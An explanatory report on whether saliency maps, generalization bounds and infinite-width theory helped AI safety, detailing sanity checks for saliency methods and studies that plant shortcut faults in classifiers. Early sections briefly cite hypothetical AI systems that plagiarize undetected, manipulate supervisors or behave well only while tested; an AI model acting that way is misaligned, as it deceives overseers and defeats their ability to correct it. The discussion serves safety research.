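# Machine learning research that was expected to help AI safety and largely did not

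## What was this research expected to do for AI safety, and what would count as help?

Machine learning is the part of computer science in which programs get their behaviour from examples instead of from rules written by a programmer. AI safety is a smaller field that studies how to keep AI systems, most of which now use machine learning, from causing harm. Safety researchers have often hoped to use other people's research on why machine learning systems work, how to explain their outputs and how to tell when those outputs are unreliable. Some of this research seemed likely to help with safety, but several large bodies of it have so far contributed little.

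Undirected research here means machine learning research that people pursue out of curiosity, to improve performance or to gain general understanding, without aiming to reduce harm from AI systems. The term describes only the motive, so the results may still turn out to help safety. The unit for counting successes and failures is the research programme, a line of work with a shared method and aim. This report mostly covers three programmes. Saliency maps are pictures or lists that score each part of an input by how much it supposedly matters to a model's output. Generalization bounds are proven upper limits on a model's error on new data. The theory of infinitely wide networks describes how training changes a network whose layers have grown without limit, a case simple enough to solve with pen and paper.

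### Networks, training and error

A neural network is a function $f(x;\theta)$ that takes an input $x$, such as the pixels of a photograph, and passes it through layers of simple operations to produce an output, such as the label "dog". The parameters $\theta$, or weights, are the adjustable numbers in those operations, and a large model has billions of them. Training sets them. A loss function $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$ measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on a collection of examples, and its gradient $\nabla\mathcal{L}$ lists how steeply the loss rises or falls as each parameter changes. The training program takes many small steps downhill:

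$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta^{(t)})$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) points out that a researcher can record every weight, gradient and intermediate value in this procedure, but that the complexity of their interactions blocks understanding.

The training error is the share of the training examples that the finished network gets wrong. The test error is the share it gets wrong on examples that were not used in training, and a network generalizes well if that share is low too. A low test error is evidence that the network will do well on future examples only under the i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") assumption, which holds that training examples and future examples are all drawn independently from one unchanging distribution. A distribution shift is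 a difference between the data in training and the data in use. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the safety field, traces some failures of learning algorithms to their reliance on assumptions of this sort. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) write in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that they had seen such a failure themselves. A speech recognizer trained on clean recordings does very badly on noisy ones, and is often highly confident in its wrong transcriptions.

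### Three routes from machine learning research to safety

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) retells, in a footnote, a story from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich that shows what safety researchers wanted. Years earlier, Dietterich's laboratory had a classifier that distinguished types of bug on microscope slides with remarkably high accuracy. It was using the bubbles in the slides, which differed in size because the laboratory had made the slides for different bugs on different days.

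One remedy would be to inspect what a model relies on. A saliency map, which shows the pixels that drove each classification, should have highlighted the bubbles, and anyone looking at it would have known not to trust the accuracy figure. Research on disentangled representations takes the same approach, trying to build networks in which each internal number stands for one recognizable feature of the world.

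Another remedy would be a proven limit on how often the model errs. Generalization bounds are the main case. A bound for the bug classifier would have limited its error on new slides, but only on slides with the same accidental link between bug and bubble. Three cases that this report covers more briefly also aim at reliability, mostly without proofs. Work on Bayesian uncertainty is meant to make a model's stated confidence trustworthy, work on domain generalization to keep accuracy up when the data change, and work on adversarial robustness to keep it up when somebody deliberately alters the input.

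The remaining route is to predict what training will produce. With a good enough theory, the laboratory could have known in advance that a network trained on those slides would learn bubble size before it learned anything about insects. The theory of infinitely wide networks is the main example, because it gives equations for the whole course of training and for the function that training produces.

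### What safety researchers expected at the time

The 2016 agenda by Taylor and colleagues records the expectations for inspection. It came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that works on the dangers of very capable AI. MIRI planned to spend about half of its time on the agenda, according to its announcement, *New paper*. One of the agenda's eight topics was "informed oversight", the problem of training a system so that an overseer can judge its actions accurately. Even a clever overseer can struggle with this because some bad actions are easier to commit than to detect. For example, a system that writes stories for human approval might plagiarize them, and the human would have to search a library to find out.

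An overseer who could examine the system's internal reasons would have more to go on than the story alone. Taylor and colleagues therefore reviewed ways of making models more transparent, including saliency methods. They cited the 2013 paper by Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman that has "saliency maps" in its title, and a 2010 method by Baehrens and colleagues that reports the gradient of a classification with respect to the input. They also described LIME, a method by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin that fits a simple linear model around a single decision to show which features of the input matter most to it. So at least one prominent safety agenda suggested that an overseer could use saliency maps and related methods.

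Taylor and colleagues doubted whether black-box methods, a category in which they included LIME and similar techniques, would scale to highly capable systems. They thought more transparent systems were a good first step, but that nobody had yet dealt with a system able to manipulate its supervisors. Amodei and colleagues gave transparency far less room. They listed it as one question among several related problems, alongside privacy and fairness, and mostly cited work on visualizing what the inside of a network represents.

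The two agendas cover guarantees in much more detail. Amodei and colleagues worried that a model in control of something important could be confidently wrong. An agent might, for example, overload a power grid because it mistakenly concludes that a region is short of electricity. They also worried that safety checks that depend on trained components could fail without anyone noticing. They wanted better ways to detect such failures and "statistical assurances about how often they'll happen". They set two requirements for a model trained on a distribution $p_0$ and used on a distribution $p^*$. The model should often do well on $p^*$, and it should recognize when it is doing badly so that it can act cautiously or ask a person.

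Amodei and colleagues write that most machine learning systems come with an "extremely brittle implicit contract", under which good performance is certain only if the training distribution $p_0$ and the test distribution $p^*$ are identical. That condition is hard to check and seldom holds. A generalization bound is a precise form of the same contract, because it uses a low training error to limit future error, provided that the source of the data stays the same. Amodei and colleagues do not mention generalization bounds in their discussion of changed data, so the link between these bounds and the assurances they wanted is an inference from what each is about. The link is awkward because they wanted assurances that hold when the data change, which the standard bounds do not provide.

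They did examine several existing ideas for handling changed data. One was to assume that the inputs may shift while the relation between input and answer stays fixed, $p_0(y\mid x) = p^*(y\mid x)$. A researcher can then estimate performance on the new data by giving each training example the weight $p^*(x)/p_0(x)$, so that examples typical of the new setting count for more. The estimate is very unstable unless the two distributions are close together. A worse problem for safety is that nobody can test the assumption without labels from the new setting, so it could fail without anyone noticing. Another idea, the premise of domain generalization, was to train on several distributions at once and hope that success on all of them would extend to an unfamiliar one. One of the team had seen this approach succeed in speech recognition.

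Taylor and colleagues set an even higher standard. They had in mind guarantees that a system would make "zero significant mistakes" after a certain period. They reviewed the tools that might lead to such guarantees and named a weakness in each.

| Existing work | What it offered | Weakness that Taylor and colleagues named |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian neural networks | Uncertainty about the network's own parameters, hence doubt about unfamiliar inputs | The model must contain the right variables, which is hard to arrange |
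| Active learning | A learner that asks a person to label the examples it cannot settle | Most versions assume very simple hypotheses or i.i.d. data |
| Conformal prediction | A set of answers that includes the right one about, say, 95 percent of the time | It needs an assumption only slightly weaker than i.i.d., and even one error may be too many |
| KWIK ("Knows What It Knows") learning | A learner that abstains when its surviving hypotheses disagree | Efficient methods exist only for simple hypotheses, and one hypothesis must be correct |

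In MIRI's 2016 talk on the agenda, *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, Jessica Taylor explained the last of these objections by saying that the true account of the universe will not be among a learner's hypotheses, because the hypotheses have to fit inside the learner. The agenda also noted that people adapt to a system once it is in use, as spammers do to spam filters, and that a guarantee that relies on unchanging data then no longer holds. For that case, Taylor and colleagues looked to adversarial machine learning, and expected that applying its techniques would take a fair bit of work. Elsewhere, the agenda gives Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how named variables depend on one another, as an example of models that are transparent by construction.

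These researchers were therefore already hedging their expectations in 2016. They saw existing machine learning as something to build on. The defects they listed, especially the reliance on i.i.d. data, recur in the later history of nearly every programme on the list.

The clearest case for prediction came later, in *Science of Deep Learning*, Marius Hobbhahn's 2022 agenda for alignment research (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend). Hobbhahn proposed taking a puzzling phenomenon in neural networks, forming a precise hypothesis about it, and testing the hypothesis until it failed or researchers had good reason to trust it. He also listed ways to check whether understanding had grown. One was whether researchers could predict if a network would learn a given property from its size, data, computing budget and training settings alone. Another was whether they could tell from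 its internal circuits if it had learned to add two-digit numbers, before running it on any addition problems. Such predictions could help safety because people can prepare for dangerous abilities or tendencies they foresee, and because ordinary tests would not expose a system that behaves well only while someone is testing it.

Hobbhahn wanted projects to benefit alignment directly wherever possible, but he thought deep learning was so poorly understood that simply improving general understanding seemed a good start. In the early stages, he put this ahead of the exact choice of topic. This is close to an argument for undirected research on safety grounds. He said he was uncertain how the agenda compared with others. One commenter, who thought it among the least useful things an alignment researcher could do, included under the same label statistical learning theory and the literature on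 the neural tangent kernel, the central object of the infinite-width theory. *Science of Deep Learning more tractably addresses the Sharp Left Turn*, another post in favour, adds the optimistic argument that general principles about neural networks should apply to future systems if those are still neural networks.

Some researchers who develop infinite-width theory have said in print that they hope such theory will help AI safety. Arthur Jacot, lead author of the 2018 paper that introduced the neural tangent kernel, co-wrote the paper by Simon and colleagues with thirteen others. They count infinite-width limits among their evidence that a scientific theory of deep learning is emerging, and they want that theory to provide "rigorous foundations for AI safety work". They reason that governments will probably have to regulate AI in some form and cannot easily regulate a technology that nobody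 can clearly describe. This promise is vaguer than the one Taylor and colleagues saw in saliency maps, where an overseer would use a particular picture to judge a particular decision.

### A standard for help

Hobbhahn's checks would show that understanding had grown, but not that anyone was safer for it. A fair verdict needs to distinguish the two. The four levels below were defined for this report and do not come from the works it discusses.

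1. Safety work cites the programme.
2. The programme changed what safety researchers do: they took up a tool, ran different experiments or dropped a plan because of it.
3. A method from the programme beat a simple baseline on a safety task, for instance by helping people find a planted fault in a model more often than they would by looking at its outputs.
4. Somebody used the programme's results in a decision about a deployed model, such as whether to release, restrict, repair or withdraw it.

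A citation is weak evidence that research helped AI safety, because citations are easy to get. Saliency maps had one by 2016, from a paragraph in a review. Ajeya Cotra writes in *Supplement to "Why AI alignment could be hard"* that vocabulary from learning theory helps her explain concepts in alignment. That helps readers, but it falls well short of making a system safer.

A programme can reach one level without reaching those below it. A hospital might keep a diagnostic model because its saliency maps look sensible, even if those maps do no better than guesswork at exposing faults. Research on saliency maps would then have reached the fourth level without the third, and would probably have created false confidence. Evidence at the fourth level is also the hardest to find, because companies need not publish how they make such decisions, so its absence is weaker evidence of failure than a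 failed experiment. "Largely did not help" means that a programme has citations and perhaps some influence on what researchers do, but little or nothing at the third and fourth levels.

This verdict holds as of October 2026, but theory can arrive long after the technology it explains. Simon and colleagues give the example of the steam engine, which came before thermodynamics and helped prompt it. They concede that theory still "plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning", but they list safety among the reasons to keep working on it. *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, a talk hosted by the safety organization FAR.AI, presents a different mathematical theory of learning that might one day let developers choose an AI system's abilities and values as precisely as materials scientists design a substance.

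According to *Quick Paper Review*, a forum post about the paper by Simon and colleagues, all but perhaps three or four research groups in the independent safety community gave up long ago on a theory that would explain deep learning. An eventual success would prove them wrong, but it would come too late for the models that companies had already released. Any count of how often undirected research helps therefore needs a stated time limit.

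## What do saliency maps compute, and which of them fail the sanity checks?

A saliency map could have exposed the bubbles on Dietterich's slides only if it depended on what the classifier had learned. In 2018, a group based mainly at Google Brain found that some popular methods produce almost the same picture for a trained network as for one with random weights, even though every method described below takes the network as an input.

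### The formulas

An image classifier computes a score for each class, such as "dog" or "cat", and chooses the class with the highest score. Let $S(x)$ be the score of the class in question, where $x$ lists the pixel values of the image. A saliency method returns a map $E(x)$ with one number per pixel. The simplest is the gradient of the score:

$$E_{\text{grad}}(x) = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

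A gradient map uses the gradient of the model's score with respect to the pixels, whereas training uses gradients with respect to the weights. A large value at a pixel means that a small change to that pixel would change the score a lot. Gradient maps often look like static. They can also miss pixels that matter, because once a feature has raised the score as far as it can, strengthening the feature has no further effect and the gradient is close to zero. Researchers call this saturation.

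Gradient times input, $x \odot \partial S/\partial x$, multiplies each entry by the pixel's own value, partly to deal with saturation. Integrated gradients instead averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline image $\bar{x}$, usually black, to the real image:

$$E_{\text{IG}}(x) = (x-\bar{x}) \odot \int_0^1 \nabla S(x_u)\,du, \qquad x_u = (1-u)\,\bar{x} + u\,x$$

Here $x_u$ is the image a fraction $u$ of the way along the line, and $\nabla S$ is the gradient with respect to the pixels. The entries add up to $S(x)-S(\bar{x})$, so the map divides the difference between the two scores among the pixels. To reduce the static, SmoothGrad averages a map over $N$ copies of the image with random noise $g_i$ added, $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i E(x+g_i)$. It can be applied to any other method.

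Guided backpropagation alters the gradient calculation itself. Many image networks consist largely of ReLU units, which output $\max(0,z)$ for a weighted sum $z$ of their inputs. To find a gradient, a program works backwards from the score to the pixels. At each ReLU, it passes the signal on if the unit was active for this image and blocks it otherwise. Guided backpropagation also blocks every negative signal:

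$$R^{l} = \mathbf{1}[f^{l}>0]\;\mathbf{1}[R^{l+1}>0]\;R^{l+1}$$

Here $f^l$ is the unit's activation, $R^{l+1}$ is the signal arriving from the output side and $R^l$ is the signal the unit passes on. Removing the negative gradients means that the result is no longer the gradient of the score. The review *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) explains that negative gradients lower the activation the researcher wants to visualize, and that removing them makes the picture sharper.

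Grad-CAM starts from a layer inside the network. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, and each filter yields a grid $A^k$ that records where its pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes the grids of the last convolutional layer, averages the gradient of the score over the $Z$ cells of each grid, and uses these averages as weights in a sum:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad E_{\text{Grad-CAM}}(x) = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

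This map is coarse, so a variant called guided Grad-CAM multiplies it, pixel by pixel, by the guided backpropagation map.

### Random weights and shuffled labels

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) argues that a network's weights encode what it has learned, so a map that stays the same when the weights change cannot help anyone debug the network. A model with two inputs, $f(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, illustrates this. Suppose training produces the weights $(3,0)$, a random draw produces $(-1,2)$, and the input is $x=(2,1)$.

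| Map | Trained weights $(3,0)$ | Random weights $(-1,2)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | $(3,0)$ | $(-1,2)$ |
| Gradient times input | $(6,0)$ | $(-2,2)$ |
| A map that only traces the input | $(2,1)$ | $(2,1)$ |

The gradient map is the list of weights, so it changes completely between the two models. The tracing map is the same for both, even though $x_2$ has no effect on the trained model.

Adebayo and colleagues randomized trained networks in two ways. Cascading randomization starts with the layer nearest the output and randomizes one more layer at each step until no learned weights remain, so the last step compares the trained network with a fully random one. Independent randomization randomizes a single layer while the others keep their learned weights, which shows how much a map depends on each layer.

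"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" randomized the weights of Inception v3, a network trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, in 17 stages. It also tested a small convolutional network and a small fully connected one (in which each unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer). Both small networks were trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing pictures.

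"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compared the maps by eye and with several measures. Spearman rank correlation measures how closely two maps agree on the order of the pixels by importance. The paper computed it both with the signs of the entries and on absolute values, which treat evidence for and against a class alike. For the ImageNet maps, it added the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch, and a correlation between summaries of the edges in each map. To calibrate the measures, it compared real maps with random ones, and every measure was close to zero.

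The second test shuffles the labels in the training data, so that a picture of a 0 might carry the label 7. Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on this data until they matched more than 95 percent of the shuffled labels. Such a network has memorized its examples and can only guess on new images. If its maps look like those of a properly trained network, they cannot explain how images relate to labels. The paper gives the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses, where a map that stayed the same after the shuffling would explain nothing about how a scan relates to the correct diagnosis.

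The table below gives the results. The entry for SmoothGrad under random weights follows the description in a textbook, *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023).

| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changes | Changes substantially |
| SmoothGrad on the gradient | Changes, but a noisy outline remains | Changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Changes | Changes and becomes more disconnected |
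| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Outline of the object remains, signs change | Outline remains, signs change |
| Guided backpropagation | Hardly changes | Changes somewhat, but still highlights most of the digit |

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the gradient and Grad-CAM pass the sanity checks, while guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM fail. Guided Grad-CAM takes its fine detail from guided backpropagation, so we would expect the two to fail together. Grad-CAM's pass is less clear-cut, because its SSIM on Inception v3 stayed as high as that of the two failing methods.

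Integrated gradients and gradient times input fall between passing and failing. Their rank correlation with the original map drops to zero almost as soon as the top layers are randomized if signs are included, but stays high if only absolute values are compared. A viewer can still make out the bird in the photograph after several stages of randomization. This happens because both methods multiply by the input, which keeps the shape of the image in the product whatever the gradient is.

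Adebayo and colleagues tested guided backpropagation, one of the methods that fail, on a network that estimates a child's age from a bone X-ray. They made a map of one X-ray, replaced all the network's weights with random numbers, and made another map of the same X-ray. The two maps look almost identical, so a radiologist who found the first convincing would have no reason to doubt the second.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also compares the maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in a picture. The detector uses no training data and no model, yet its output closely resembles a guided backpropagation map. Viewers can easily mistake such a map for an explanation because they expect the evidence for "bird" to be at the bird's edges.

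To explain why saliency maps show edges, "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" analyses a network with one layer and a single three-by-three filter. The gradient at a pixel then depends only on which of the nine nearby units are active. This pattern of activity is the same throughout a uniform region, so the map is flat there. The pattern changes at edges, so even the plain gradient outlines objects in this small network.

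### Why guided backpropagation traces the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proved that guided backpropagation approximately reconstructs its input in a simple random network. A two-pixel example illustrates the mechanism. The network has the filters $(1,1)$, $(1,-1)$, $(-1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, each included twice, once with an output weight of $+1$ and once with $-1$.

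In this untrained network, the image $(1,0)$ activates both copies of the filter $(1,1)$ and both copies of $(1,-1)$. In the plain gradient, the copies with opposite output weights cancel, which leaves $(0,0)$. Guided backpropagation discards the copies with negative output weights, and the rest add up to $(1,1)+(1,-1)=(2,0)$, which is the original image at twice the brightness. For the image $(0,1)$, guided backpropagation with the same filters gives $(0,2)$.

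The theorem covers a convolutional network with one hidden layer, Gaussian random weights and many filters. An active filter must point roughly towards the image patch it is applied to, so the average of the active filters does too. Guided backpropagation gives every active filter a positive weight, so it recovers the image, $E_{\text{GBP}}(x) \approx x$, regardless of the class. The plain gradient mixes positive and negative weights and yields random noise.

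Small filters make the reconstruction easy. Nie and colleagues calculate that about a thousand three-by-three filters are enough to keep the error below 0.1 for images with three colour channels. In their experiments, a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units produced a less clear reconstruction than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

Guided backpropagation on a trained network still reconstructs parts of the image, but only the patches with edges or other particular patterns, because the early layers respond mainly to those. Nie and colleagues tested this on VGG-16, a standard image classifier. When they kept the trained convolutional layers and randomized the later, fully connected ones, the map stayed almost the same.

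The choice of class hardly affected the guided backpropagation map either. When a photograph of a panda was altered imperceptibly so that VGG-16 labelled it "busby", a kind of fur hat, the gradient map changed a great deal but the guided backpropagation map hardly changed. In *When Explanations Lie* (2019), Leon Sixt and colleagues found that many maps from the wider family of methods that modify backpropagation converge in a similar way. They also found that the problem arises only when the backpropagation rule is changed.

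### Shifting the input

A year before the randomization tests, *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) proposed the opposite check, which changes something irrelevant and requires the map to stay the same. In the two-input model with weights $(3,0)$ and $x=(2,1)$, the output is 6. Subtracting 2 from the first input of every example and adding a constant 6 to the model to compensate leaves the output at 6 and the gradient at $(3,0)$. But the input is now $(0,1)$, so gradient times input changes from $(6,0)$ to $(0,0)$.

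Kindermans and colleagues tested whether saliency maps for MNIST digits stayed the same when the inputs were shifted but the network's outputs were not. They shifted all the pixel values from the range 0 to 1 to the range −1 to 0, and adjusted the constants in the first layer to keep the outputs identical. Gradient times input failed. Integrated gradients passed with a black image as its baseline, because black shifts along with the data, but failed with a baseline of zeros. When they shifted the images by a checkered pattern instead, integrated gradients failed with the black baseline too, and the pattern appeared in the map. SmoothGrad got the same result as the method it was applied to.

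Guided backpropagation passed because the two networks have the same weights and the same active units. A method can therefore do perfectly on one of these checks and completely fail another, so passing a single check isn't enough to show that a method is reliable.

### Objections to the randomization tests

The first dispute was about how to measure change. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), a workshop paper that preceded the main one, made the broader claim that random and trained networks produce similar explanations. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), who had helped to invent integrated gradients, defended the method in *A Note about*. Nearly 80 percent of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black, and with a black baseline, integrated gradients gives those pixels a score of zero for every possible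 network. When two maps are compared by absolute value, these shared zeros make them correlate strongly, however much the scores of the other pixels differ.

The same effect occurs in the toy model. For the input $(2,0)$, gradient times input gives $(6,0)$ with the trained weights and $(-2,0)$ with the random ones. The two maps become identical once we take their absolute values and rescale them.

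When Sundararajan and Taly counted only the pixels that were not black, the correlation fell to about 0.4 once the output layer was randomized, roughly what two random gradients multiplied by the same image would give. When they kept the signs and included all pixels, it fell to zero. They did not claim to show that such maps are trustworthy, and they agreed that people look at the pictures, not the numbers behind them. The main paper reported the rank correlation both with and without signs, and its criticism of integrated gradients is mostly about what a viewer can see.

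Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, measured the effect of multiplying by the input. Without this step, the SSIM between the integrated gradients maps of the original and randomized Inception network was almost half as large. They also tested BERT, a language model, on judging whether a sentence was positive or negative, and its maps changed as soon as randomization began, with or without the multiplication. BERT represents each word by many numbers, and the method adds up their scores, so positive and negative values largely cancel. A method's failure on photographs may therefore be weak evidence about how it behaves on text.

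Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected to the choice of task. An MNIST image contains a digit and nothing else, so a correct map should highlight the digit. A random network's map may highlight it too, because the digit is all there is to highlight. The two maps then agree, and their agreement says nothing against the method. In the terms of causal inference, the task is a confounder, since it determines both what the network learns and which images the researcher tests it on. Yona and Greenfeld therefore average over several tasks $t$ that could have produced the image:

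$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big[E(x; M_t) - E(x; M')\big]\,\Pr(t \mid x)$$

Here $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is a random network. The original test is the special case in which $t$ is always the ordinary task.

They then designed three tasks in which the right answer depends on only part of the image. In the first, the network had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In the second, each image contained a digit and sometimes an added shape, and they trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. In the third, they put two ImageNet pictures together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. In all three tasks, guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks. In the tasks with several objects, it highlighted the object that determined the answer.

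This shows that guided backpropagation does not ignore the weights altogether, but the evidence consists largely of example maps compared by eye, a practice Adebayo and colleagues warned against. The result is also consistent with what Nie and colleagues found. If trained convolutional layers determine which patches appear in the map, then a network that has learned to discard the baboon early on will produce a map without it. Guided backpropagation might then reveal what the early layers filter out but almost nothing about how the later layers distinguish between classes. This explanation is an inference that neither paper tests.

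Yona and Greenfeld instead suspect that the modified test is too weak a basis for choosing between methods, because both the gradient and guided backpropagation pass it.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, went after the measurements and the randomization itself. SSIM contains a factor that depends on how two patches $A$ and $B$ vary together:

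$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}$$

If the patches are unrelated, the covariance $\sigma_{AB}$ is zero and the factor is close to zero, because $C_2$ is a small constant. Low similarity counts as success in the randomization test, so a method that returned random noise would get a nearly perfect score. The gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which may explain part of the gradient map's good result.

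Randomizing the weights from the top layer down also leaves much of the network's behaviour in place. The lower layers still respond strongly to some parts of the image and weakly to others, and random weights above them tend to preserve the difference. Binder and colleagues derive a formula for how often random weights would reverse it. If every unit in one group is at least ten times as active as every unit in another group of the same size, the formula implies that the weaker group outweighs a positive contribution from the stronger one in no more than about 3 percent of random draws of the weights.

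Some networks also have skip connections, which carry a layer's output past the next few layers unchanged. In one such network, ResNet-34, randomizing a layer that a skip connection bypasses left the class scores strongly correlated with the original ones. An accurate saliency map should hardly change in that case, which would count against it in the test.

Binder and colleagues also ran an occlusion test, blurring the regions that a map scores highest and measuring how far the class score falls. On 1,000 ImageNet images, guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes shares of the score back through the layers, did substantially better than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. This reverses the ranking from the randomization test. The result supports guided backpropagation less than it appears to, because blurring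 the outline of a centred object would probably lower the class score even if the region came from an edge detector. Binder and colleagues also note that occlusion creates images unlike any in the training data.

They accept that changing the weights should change the explanation, but they advise using the test only to decide whether a method passes, never to rank the methods that pass.

Whether a saliency method passes the sanity checks may depend on the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) tested networks that find and label several objects in one picture. They scored the maps by eye on six features, using only 15 images. Guided backpropagation received 7 points on a detector called EfficientDet-D0 and 1 point on an older one, Faster R-CNN. EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLU units, so guided backpropagation blocks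 nothing and reduces to the ordinary gradient. On Faster R-CNN, the randomized network produced a checkerboard pattern that raised the structural similarity score (SSIM). In their view, the outcome depended more on the detector than on the saliency method.

### What a pass establishes, and how researchers use the tests now

If a map fails the randomization test on a given network and task, it would look much the same whatever the network had learned. Passing the test establishes very little, because an incorrect map can also change when the weights do. In the toy model, a faulty program might swap the two entries of the gradient map, returning $(0,3)$ for the trained weights and $(2,-1)$ for the random ones. This map passes the test, yet for the trained weights it attributes the output entirely to the input that has no effect.

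Adebayo and colleagues presented their tests as a check to run before using a method, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning* likewise calls the randomization test a necessary condition. Designers of new methods soon began to cite passing the tests as evidence for their methods. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) reports a pass under the heading of verifying the method's efficacy, next to a test that deletes the highlighted pixels and retrains the classifier.

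*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies existing methods, including gradient times input and LRP, so that they pass the checks. The modification compares the gradients of all the classes and zeroes the pixels that appear irrelevant to the chosen class. The paper claims only that this "possibly" improves the quality of the map. It also calls for subtler checks, because randomizing a layer or the training labels severely disrupts a network.

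The 2018 tests were still in use as a minimum standard in 2025 and 2026. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) treats it as an established puzzle that modified backpropagation maps change little when the network's weights are randomized. It argues that these maps represent the input information the network uses, and that reading them as importance scores is a mistake. It also notes that such methods have had some success in detecting accidental correlations like the one between bugs and bubbles, so interest in them continued after they failed the check.

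*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), lists failed sanity checks among the common failures of saliency methods. Sarpong and Commey ask researchers who publish a map to state the assumptions behind it, such as the baseline. They also cite Krishna and colleagues, who compared six methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Randomization tests cannot show which of two conflicting maps is right, or whether either would help a person find a fault.

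## Did saliency maps help anyone find faults in models?

A saliency map can pass the randomization tests and still be useless to its reader. To test whether maps help, researchers have built models with known faults and checked whether the maps revealed those faults, or whether people using the maps found them. The maps often showed a planted fault to people who already knew where to look, but seldom helped anyone else notice it.

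### Planted shortcuts

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained networks to tell birds from dogs and gave them several kinds of fault. One was a shortcut that let the network rely on the background, because every bird was pasted onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The network then sorted empty skies from empty forests with 97 percent accuracy, so it had clearly learned the backgrounds. Saliency maps from 15 methods showed this, with structural similarity (SSIM) scores of 0.78 to 0.98 against a reference map that marked only the background.

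Wrong labels were much harder to spot. Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10 percent of the training labels, then compared maps of the same image from a network that had learned the wrong label and one that had learned the right label. The maps' structural similarity (SSIM) was 0.73 or higher for every method, so they gave little sign of the error. Maps were also a poor guide to whether an input was the kind of data the network was trained on. For a picture of clothing, a network trained on clothing and one trained on handwritten digits produced gradient maps that looked much alike (SSIM 0.7), although the two maps ranked the pixels in unrelated orders.

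Adebayo and colleagues then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Each tester saw photographs of dogs, the model's predictions and a set of maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether to recommend the model for sale. With gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients maps, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model and 2, 2 and 3 for the model that relied on backgrounds. Most testers noticed that the second model's maps did not highlight what they expected, yet some recommended it anyway. Testers more firmly rejected the model trained with wrong labels, but mainly because its predictions were wrong, which they could see without the maps. The researchers caution that people might rely on maps more in a task they know nothing about.

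### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In practice, the user often does not know what the fault might be. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an engineer who receives a model for diagnosing arthritis from knee X-rays and has not been told that it relies on a tag one hospital prints on its images. The researchers planted three such signals (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background) in models for hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs. They counted a model as faulty if adding the signal to a clean image moved the prediction to the linked class more than 85 percent of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10 percent of the time for every signal.

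The table gives the average SSIM for the tag in X-rays of hands, where the task was to estimate the patient's age group. The ideal map marks only the tag.

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model on a tagged image, against the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Sound model on a tagged image, against the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
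| Faulty against sound model, both on a clean image | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The top row shows that the maps mark the tag when the model uses it. But the scores in the middle row are only 0.09 to 0.21 lower, so the maps also tend to mark the tag when the model ignores it, and an engineer who trusted them would raise many false alarms.

The bottom row represents a user who has only clean images because she does not know that the tag matters. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not warn her. For three of the four methods, the numbers support this conclusion less directly than it suggests. The paper itself treats an SSIM between 0.2 and 0.4 as weak similarity, so those maps did differ between the two models, but she has only the faulty model and cannot compare them. No method reliably exposed the blurred background, even to a user who knew about it.

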